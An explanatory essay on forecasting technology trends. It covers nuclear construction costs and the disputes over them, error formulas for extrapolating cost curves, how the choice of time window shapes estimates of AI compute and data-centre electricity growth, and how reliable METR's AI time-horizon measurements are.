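| France | 1.5 to 3.5 times | Escobar Rangel and Lévêque and the earlier estimate | $7,500 to $17,500 |
| South Korea | 0.6 times | Pielke | $3,000 |
| China | 0.25 to 0.5 times | Pielke; Liu and colleagues | $1,250 to $2,500 |

The highest forecast, 40 times the lowest, is hard to believe because a country would stop building long before a reactor cost $50,000 per kilowatt. The United States did stop. This complicates Nordhaus's observation that countries which kept building have had stable or falling costs, because low costs are one reason countries keep building. When an expensive country drops out, the average cost of new reactors worldwide can level off even if no one has learned to build them more cheaply.

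### What the critics disputed

All of these are overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. In *A Reply to “Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that nobody can build a reactor overnight and that long construction is one of the technology's main problems. Suppose two reactors each have an overnight cost of $4,000 per kilowatt, spent evenly over construction and borrowed at 8% a year. With interest, a reactor that takes five years costs about $4,900 per kilowatt and one that takes twelve years costs about $6,600, or 35% more. American construction times did lengthen about that much, from 40–60 months in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s. If construction lengthens from five years to twelve at 8% interest, a sevenfold rise in overnight cost becomes a ninefold rise in what the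 owner pays.

Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues made the same objection in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noting that interest averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied to both critiques in *Apples and oranges*, arguing that interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and decades that they hide any trend in construction itself. An investor needs the full cost, but someone who wants to know whether builders are improving should not mistake a rise in interest rates for a decline in skill. Leaving interest out entirely goes too far, because it ignores the cost of delays, and slow building is also poor performance. Applying one interest rate to every reactor's actual construction time would count the delays but not the differences in national finance.

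Koomey and colleagues also questioned the data, pointing out that the French audit had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, on a total of €73 billion. If the missing costs were spread evenly, every reactor would cost 14% more and the trend would stay the same. The trend would change only if the missing costs belonged mainly to later reactors, which is difficult to check because the audit reports reactors in pairs.

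The South Korean data are a more serious weakness, because South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era. The figures came from the national nuclear utility, and no outsider had audited them. Gilbert and colleagues found that the number of South Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 in different parts of the 2016 paper. Only 24 existed in 2014, so some of the costs were probably estimates for unfinished plants. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the dataset online, which answers the complaint that nobody could inspect it but does not verify the utility's figures.

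Koomey and colleagues also wanted to exclude the earliest reactors, which were small demonstration plants or were sold at a fixed price by manufacturers trying to create a market. Japan's first reactor, a 10-megawatt demonstration unit begun in 1960, cost about $12,400 per kilowatt. Reactors begun after that and up to the late 1970s mostly cost $1,300–2,400, and those from the 1980s onwards $2,200–5,700. Japanese costs therefore rose over time unless the demonstration plants are included, in which case they fell. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) kept the early reactors and described costs changing from a rapid fall to a rapid rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. The critics seem right to exclude demonstration units when forecasting the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant, because the cost of a 10-megawatt one is a poor guide to it.

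Gilbert and colleagues then looked at a different quantity, the gap between a reactor's budget and its final cost. In a sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97% had gone over budget. The median overrun was 65% and the average was 117%, compared with averages of 71% for hydroelectric dams, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. Lovering and colleagues correctly replied that overruns are not a cost trend. A country could overrun every budget by 65% while its reactors became cheaper, if the budgets also fell. But reference class forecasting uses overruns, and they are more useful than the trend to someone who already has a budget.

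The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that American costs rose dramatically and that no single learning rate applies to nuclear power everywhere. Koomey and colleagues quote the 2016 paper's statement of the second point to complain that its pooled graphs ignore that point.

Researchers still disagree about whether rising costs are inherent to nuclear power. Pielke blames policy, especially new safety rules that regulators imposed on half-built plants, and says the countries that controlled their costs had centralised authority and standard designs. A forecaster could use those features to choose which countries to include. That rule would include South Korea and China, but also France, where costs rose by at least half. Liu and colleagues attribute the French rise to a switch in the 1980s from a proven American design to a national one. They may be right, but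 changing the rule to exclude France after seeing its costs would make it much weaker evidence than a rule fixed beforehand.

Reactors of a single design may be a more useful reference class than all the reactors in a country. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that French costs fell as builders repeated similar reactors, and according to Pielke the large increases came when the country moved to more complex designs. At Vogtle, the second of the two new units cost less than the first. If this pattern holds, a forecaster should expect the tenth copy of a design to cost somewhat less than earlier copies and the next design to cost more, even in the same country.

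### Borrowing the error instead of the rate

Farmer and Lafond found a way to use other technologies without borrowing their growth rates. They take the rate from the technology's own record and use the others to find out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. In their random walk, the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. From m past changes, the forecaster estimates the drift as

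μ̂ = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) / m.

Only the first and last costs appear, because the costs between them cancel when the yearly changes are added. The forecast for τ years ahead is yₜ + μ̂τ.

The expected squared error is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m). Each of the τ future shocks has variance K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift has variance K²/m, and its error repeats every year for τ years, so it contributes τ²K²/m.

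For short forecasts the first term dominates, and a longer record hardly helps. When τ equals m, the terms are equal, so in a 20-year forecast based on 20 years of data, error in the estimated trend contributes as much to the forecast error as future shocks do. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), which multiplies this formula in practice, accounts for K also being an estimate.

Farmer and Lafond back-tested the formula from every possible past date, using only the latest six years of data available at each date and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. To pool the results, they had to divide each error by the technology's estimated K, because yearly price fluctuations are about 19 times as large for memory chips as for neoprene rubber.

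The squared errors grew with distance roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the same carry-over of shocks that Way and colleagues allowed for in their cost forecasts. The fraction that carries over, θ, averaged 0.25 when estimated separately for each technology, but matching the size of the errors required a value of 0.63. Both figures are uncertain, because most of the records are too short to estimate θ well. The safer choice for a forecaster is 0.63, because it reproduces the size of the errors that such forecasts actually made.

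Solar modules provide a worked example. They cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the 33 yearly changes before then gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For ten years ahead:

central forecast: 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0

standard error without autocorrelation: 0.15 × √13.0 = 0.54

About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard errors of the central forecast. Two standard errors are 1.08 on the logarithmic scale, so dividing and multiplying the central forecast by e^1.08, or 2.95, gives an interval from $0.10 to $0.89.

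With autocorrelation, 13.0 gives way to

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²),

which is 23.5 when θ = 0.63. The standard error rises to 0.15 × √23.5 = 0.73, and the interval widens to $0.07 to $1.29. The chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013 rises from about 3% to about 8%. The central forecast is still $0.30.

In the same back-tests, forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record used for each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, as expected if trends are fairly stable. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to end up higher than forecast, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

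### Comparing by year or by experience

A forecaster who borrows a rate from other technologies must decide whether to apply it per year or per doubling of cumulative output. Suppose the cumulative output of the technologies in a class grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year while their costs fell half as fast, at 0.05. If a new technology's cumulative output grows at 0.30 a year, its projected cost after ten years is 61% of the starting level using the yearly rate, but 22% using the experience curve.

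In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) back-tested both approaches on 51 products and technologies and found that extrapolating costs from cumulative output, or experience, worked about as well as extrapolating them from time. The two approaches agree when cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate r, as it does for solar power and most other products. If cost changes by ω per unit of growth in experience, it then changes by μ = ωr each year.

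For the experience curve, the expected squared error is

σ²(τ + (sum of future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If experience keeps growing at its past steady rate, the bracket reduces to τ + τ²/m. If growth doubles, the second term quadruples. With 20 past changes and a ten-year forecast, the bracket then rises from 15 to 30, and the typical error grows by about 40%. A forecaster who uses an experience curve to study a sudden expansion is therefore using it where it is least certain.

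In their back-tests, Lafond and colleagues gave experience curves the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but the curves still did no better than simple time trends. For an ordinary forecast, the time trend is therefore easier to use and just as good. Estimating the effect of a subsidy requires the experience curve, along with the assumption that production causes the fall in cost.

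### Technologies that leave long records

Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability. Of the 53 technologies they tested, 39 are chemicals, and many of those records come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Their sample therefore largely represents the post-war chemical industry rather than technology in general.

They also dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. Six of these were energy technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen by an average of 14% a year in the 20-year series. This filter suits a study of improving technologies, but it relies on the complete record, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. Forecasters have to use the unfiltered group to estimate the chance that a young technology's costs will not fall at all. In that group, the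 chance was about one in five overall and six in ten for energy technologies.

The original 66 technologies are probably also a favourable sample. People keep price records for products that sell for decades, while a technology that stays too expensive tends to disappear before anyone has 15 years of data. Singh and colleagues found that reliable performance records cover only a small part of all patented technology. When Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random, their results barely changed. This shows that their conclusions don't depend on a few unusual cases, but it gives no information about technologies that were never in the sample.

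The bias toward technologies that improved affects the average rate more than the size of errors. Someone forecasting solar modules in 2013 already knew they had improved for 33 years, so other improving technologies were a reasonable reference class. Those technologies are not a reasonable class for something that left the laboratory last year.

### How often trends jump

A reference class can also be used to estimate the chance that a trend will break suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* searched nearly 40 historical trends for jumps. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention added 50, that would be a 25-year jump. The search found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller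 or less certain. The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern* for ship size in 1858, the first nuclear weapons for explosive power in 1945 and a new superconductor for operating temperature in 1987.

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in about 40 trends, but it had looked mainly at trends that seemed likely to contain one. That is a sensible way to find examples, but it makes one in four a poor estimate of how common jumps are. Suppose researchers follow 40 trends for 100 years each. They pick 20 because someone suspects a jump and 20 at random, and find nine jumps in the suspected group and one in the random group. The pooled rate is ten jumps in 4,000 trend-years, or 2.5% per trend per decade. The rate in the random group is only 0.5% per trend per decade, though that estimate is based on a single jump.

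The count of large jumps also depends on the metric. AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons represented thousands of years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Two of its ten large jumps, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, are both in the time needed to send a message across the ocean. The first cable failed within weeks, so the second could make the same improvement again.

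Farmer and Lafond's cost records look much smoother. They contain some clear breaks in trend, but the forecast errors gave little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than a bell curve implies. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result because one ship or one bomb can set a record, while an average price moves only when producers sell the new product in quantity. Forecasters of frontier performance should therefore allow for jumps that would seem almost impossible if they used price series as their reference class.

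## Choosing the years

When a technology has a long enough record, a forecaster can use its own growth rate instead of borrowing one from other technologies, but still has to choose which years to include. Official estimates of electricity use by American data centres give growth of 1% a year for one period and 17% a year for another.

### How one unusual year changes the slope

Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 10 in year 1 to 320 in year 6, except that the value for year 4 is 240 instead of 80. Dividing the last value in a window by the first, and taking the root for the number of years between them, gives a growth factor for every possible window:

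| Start | End: year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2.9x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| Year 2 | | 2.0x | 3.5x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| Year 3 | | | 6.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| Year 4 | | | | 0.7x | 1.2x |
| Year 5 | | | | | 2.0x |

Ten of the 15 windows give the usual rate. Those that end in year 4 overstate it and those that start there understate it, with the largest errors in the shortest windows. A column that is too high and a row that is too low therefore suggest one unusually high value. If growth had changed pace in year 4, all the windows after that date would give similar rates, which would differ from those of the earlier windows.

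A regression uses all six values. Its slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)·ln xᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average date. Each value's influence depends on its distance from the middle of the window. The value for year 4 is close to the middle, so although it is three times too high, it raises the fitted rate only from 2x to 2.06x per year. The same error in year 6 would raise the rate to 2.34x. A line through the first and last values ignores year 4 completely, but an error in year 6 would raise its slope to 2.49x.

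The two methods can also disagree when every value is accurate. A line through the end points weights each of the five yearly changes at 20%. The regression gives the middle change 26% and the first and last changes 14% each, because growth in the middle year raises half of the points, while growth in the final year raises only one. If a quantity grows by 10% a year for four years and then doubles, the end points give 24% a year and the regression gives 20%. The end points are more suitable if shocks to the series last, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, and the regression is more suitable if they fade.

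### Why OpenAI's estimate was so high

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5x per year. Compute had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system.

AlexNet is a reasonable starting point, because its success drew many researchers to deep learning. The end of the window is harder to defend. OpenAI chose well-known results that had "used a lot of compute for their time", and separately listed some important results that used less. The second list included the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI estimated that the transformer took about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, and roughly the same amount as a 2014 translation system. A line from AlexNet to the transformer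 paper gives a doubling time of about 14 months. That would be a poor estimate of growth in the largest training runs, but it shows how much the doubling time depends on the choice of last point.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger set of 123 systems. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. To find out why OpenAI's figure was so different, they fitted the trend again for OpenAI's period alone, with and without the models that had used exceptional amounts of compute:

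| Window | All models (95% interval) | Without the largest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 months (3.2–7.8) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 months (3.1–6.0) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 months (5.0–6.8) |

Using OpenAI's years almost reproduces OpenAI's result, even though the sample has twice as many models. Over five years, compute grows about 205,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, so the choice of years changes the forecast by a factor of about 140.

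Growth over the whole period is slower than in either half. If growth were measured between end points, the whole would be an average of the two halves, but separate regression lines do not have to meet. The line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the second starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. Without the largest models the drop is only about fivefold, so much of it comes from a few very large systems near the end of the first half.

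Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result. A single trend may have slowed after 2017. Or a separate group of very large models may have appeared in late 2015, when a few companies began spending far more than anyone had before. In that case, OpenAI's line would run from ordinary models to models in this new group.

They prefer the second explanation, partly because a single fast trend fitted later events badly. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. They also cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. The Go-playing systems, like year 4 in the invented example, made growth look very fast in windows that ended with them and very slow in windows that began with them.

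The evidence for a separate group of large models is suggestive but not strong. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a numerical threshold to match. They also tried two other thresholds, which changed the results little. The doubling time from 2016 to 2022 stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 months for ordinary models and between 10.3 and 11.6 months for large ones.

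Chance may also explain part of the difference. The 95% interval for the early window runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.7 months of the full period. A forecaster in 2018 could have calculated an interval like this one without later data. Over five years, the low end implies growth of about 2.8 million times and the high end about 800 times.

### Following the fast rate until it breaks

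Two months after OpenAI published its estimate, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, was already asking what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser worked out the consequences in detail in 2022, in CSET's *AI and Compute*. (CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research group at Georgetown University.)

If the price of compute did not change, training a single leading model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, this would happen only 11 months later. Chips would run out even sooner, because by December 2025 training one model would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser knew that their estimate of the chip supply was rough, but ten times as many chips would delay the limit by only a year.

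They concluded that the trend had to break and might already be slowing. GPT-3 had fallen below the line. Nvidia's researchers had estimated the compute for a trillion-parameter model, which would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021.

A quick way to check any steep trend is to extend it until it reaches an obvious limit. This can show that the growth rate will not last, but not what rate will replace it. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, starting from the same level in December 2017, the cost of a model would also pass US GDP in about 2032.

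No model has come close to costing that much. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all its computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which is less than 0.2% of US GDP. Lohn and Musser were therefore right that growth could not continue at the 2018 rate. But Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has still grown 5x per year since 2020. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. The 5x rate is close to the 4.3x per year that Sevilla and colleagues found over ten years, so the long window gave a better forecast than either the boom before 2018 or the lull that followed it.

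### Data-centre electricity, from 1% to 17% a year

Forecasts of the electricity used by computers have been both too high and too low. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy would need half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the 8% figure about eight times too high. No growth rate could have corrected a forecast that started from such an inflated level. Data centres used 1.5% of US electricity in 2006, although that figure excludes computers in homes and offices.

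The laboratory has since produced the standard estimates of electricity use by American data centres. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) put it at 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2014. It had grown by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by 4% from 2010 to 2014. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated 76 TWh for 2018 and 176 TWh for 2023. The latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), gives 192 TWh for 2024.

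These figures don't form a single series, because the newer estimates put use in 2014 at only 58 TWh, according to Berkeley Lab (2025). Comparing 70 TWh in 2014 with 192 TWh in 2024 would mix a change of method with real growth. The table therefore uses the 2016 estimates for growth before 2014 and the newer ones for growth after it:

| Start | End: 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
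| 2000 | 14% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| 2005 | | 4% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 2010 | | | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 2014 | | | | 7% | 13% |
| 2018 | | | | | 17% |

Use grew 9% a year from 2000 to 2024 and from 2010 to 2024, but 17% a year from 2018 to 2024. If it grows from 192 TWh in 2024 at 1% a year, it will reach about 204 TWh in 2030, compared with about 325 TWh at 9% and about 485 TWh at 17%.

The table also shows how easily someone could cherry-pick a window that gives the answer they want. A company that wanted to show that data centres are no burden on the grid could have quoted the 1%, and an opponent of new data centres could quote the 17%. Both figures would be accurate. People can also end up with such a window unintentionally, because a trend attracts the most attention just after an exceptional run.

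### Why efficiency held the total down, and then did not

Demand for computing kept growing rapidly after 2010. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues found that data centres worldwide handled about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, but used only 6% more electricity. Computing therefore grew by about 26% a year while the electricity per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year:

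1.26 × 0.80 = 1.01.

Total electricity use was nearly flat because rapid gains in efficiency almost cancelled out rapid growth in computing. If computing had grown by 50% a year, electricity use would have grown by 20% a year with the same gains in efficiency. Someone who saw only the total could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the market had stopped growing.

Much of the gain came from keeping servers busier. Businesses moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres, where each server did more, so operators needed fewer. Growth in server shipments to American data centres fell from 15% a year in 2000–2005 to 3% after 2010. Newer servers also used less power when idle, and operators improved cooling. In their 2016 report, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that data centres would have used 60% more electricity in 2014 if these practices had stayed at their 2010 level.

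Some of these savings can happen only once. Engineers divide a data centre's total electricity use by what its computing equipment uses, and a ratio of 1 means that no electricity goes to cooling or other overheads. The average was about 2.0 in 2007. Smith and colleagues estimate that it was 1.145 in 2024 for facilities serving AI equipment, so eliminating all overheads in those facilities would save less than 13% of their electricity.

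Meanwhile, the number of servers in American data centres rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, including 4.2 million with AI chips. The number of other servers grew by about 10 million, so AI is not the only cause. But the power needs of AI servers have also been rising quickly. Each new generation of chips does more computing per unit of energy, but demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency.

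The 2016 report missed this change. It projected that electricity use would rise by only 4% from 2014 to 2020, to 73 TWh. Data Center Dynamics noted that actual use in 2018, at 76 TWh, was already above every scenario in the report. The error was larger than the gap between 73 and 76 TWh suggests, because the newer estimates start from a lower level, 58 TWh in 2014. Growth of 4% from that level would have given 60 TWh in 2020.

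Smith and colleagues now expect use to rise by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, and to reach 649 TWh in 2030. Their range for 2030, 521 to 843 TWh, is entirely above the 485 TWh implied by the fastest window in the table. They used forecasts of server and chip shipments to estimate how much power the equipment would draw, rather than extending a past growth rate. The result depends on those forecasts being right, but it can include an acceleration that has barely begun to affect total use.

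### Rules for choosing a window

A forecaster should choose the window before calculating any slopes, using a rule or an event that matters for some other reason. AlexNet is a good example, and the exact year hardly affects the result. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months when starting in 2010 and 5.7 months when starting in 2012. The window should normally run to the latest available data, except in a series of records, such as that of the fastest supercomputers. A forecaster who starts the window at a bend they saw on a graph has not chosen the date independently and needs a stricter statistical test.

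The forecast should also include the slopes for neighbouring windows. A full table is best, but even moving the start and end by a year or two will reveal a fragile result. If the growth rate changes enough to affect a decision based on the forecast, the forecaster should report the range of rates.

Outliers need similar treatment. The forecaster should give the slope with and without them, and state the rule used to identify them. Sevilla and colleagues excluded five of their 123 systems because each used compute more than two standard deviations below the average, on a logarithmic scale, for models published within 18 months of it. They kept the unusually large models in their main comparison because they wanted to study the systems advancing the field. Such models should stay in a forecast of the largest training run, but should probably be left out of a forecast of typical runs.

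A short, recent window can still be the right choice if the cause of growth has changed. The best evidence for such a change comes from outside the series, such as orders for a new kind of equipment. Recency alone is not enough, as two back-tests on the data-centre figures show:

| Forecast | Using the latest window | Using the whole record | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2010 for 2014 | 66 TWh | 79 TWh | 58 TWh |
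| Made in 2014 for 2024 | 64 TWh | 110 TWh | 192 TWh |

The recent window gave a better forecast in 2010, when the shift to cloud computing was already slowing growth. It gave a much worse one in 2014, because the servers that would end the flat period had not yet arrived in large numbers.

A short window also makes the estimated rate less certain. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error of a six-year forecast is about 26% larger with six past yearly changes than with 24, if the yearly fluctuations are equally large. The short window is probably still the better choice for data centres. If growth continues at the 17% a year seen since 2018, a forecaster who uses the 9% average since 2000 will underestimate electricity use in 2030 by about a third.

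## Checking that the measure still means the same thing

A trend's slope can also change because the measuring method changed, as with Berkeley Lab's revised estimates of data-centre electricity use. Unlike electricity, AI ability has no fixed unit, so researchers build scales from test results. While a scale is still in use, the same step on it can come to mean a different amount of ability, or AI systems can exceed what its tests can measure. The best-known scale of this kind is METR's time horizon.

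### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon using a suite of 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks in the suite are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

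METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. Each model then tries each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

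t(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so t(80%) = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) = 1.19 hours, or 71 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

The hours measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always completes about a third, never completes another third and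 sometimes completes the rest.

### What the analyst's choices do to the result

In March 2026, METR researcher Barry tested how much the horizons depend on the analysis. The last row of the table shows the interval that Cotra (2026) reports for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the fitting procedure | up to 20% lower for recent models |
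| Fitting a different curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min) |
| Capping every task at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | roughly 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% interval) |

METR had corrected the fitting error before Barry wrote. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated both growth and the latest values. Cutting the last value in a series by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. If a forecaster measures growth between the first and last values, the cut lengthens the doubling time by 6% when the record spans six doublings and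 by 19% when it spans only two.

The logistic curve also tends to inflate recent horizons. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% adds a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure at even odds. Flattening the curve reduces that penalty, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. That change can only raise Opus 4.6's success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

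Of the alternatives Barry tried, a logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. That curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, which is some reason to prefer the lower figure.

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding a few public machine-learning tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Barry therefore suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Most other models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%.

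Uncertain task lengths are another weakness. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is fragile, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes made no difference to Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

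These corrections overlap, so a forecaster can't simply multiply them. Combining the private tasks with the noise correction puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5 hours 20 minutes, just above the lower end of the interval that comes from the choice of tasks. Barry considers that choice the largest source of uncertainty.

### When an error changes the slope

Errors of this size make any one model's horizon unreliable, but they may barely change the growth rate. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the slope of the horizon's logarithm over time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.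 Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. Suppose METR has the right times for one-hour tasks, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. If the measured time horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, it seems to have doubled four times but has really doubled only three times, so a measured doubling time of four months should be 5.3 months. In a record that begins with one-second tasks, the same error removes only one doubling out of about 16. The long-run trend would therefore hardly change, even though the recent trend would look much too fast.

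This is a real possibility because no one has successfully completed most of METR's longer tasks in its human trials. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors repeats a colleague's warning that systematic errors in the estimated task times could distort how much growth seemed to accelerate in 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that a similar bias would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this cannot be checked with the public data.

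Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that gained ability at a constant pace would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

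### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On a curve with a β of 0.6, a model with a 64-hour horizon should pass 70% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 128-hour horizon should pass 78%. Doubling the horizon therefore raises the expected score by only eight percentage points. If the suite has 31 tasks of this length, each scored pass or fail, the chance selection of tasks typically moves the score by about eight points too, so its scores could not reliably distinguish the two models.

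The problem is worse in practice because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to help estimate the far end of the curve. The analyst's assumptions about the curve's shape therefore matter most for the newest models, which determine whether a trend seems to be bending. For these reasons, Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra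 can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

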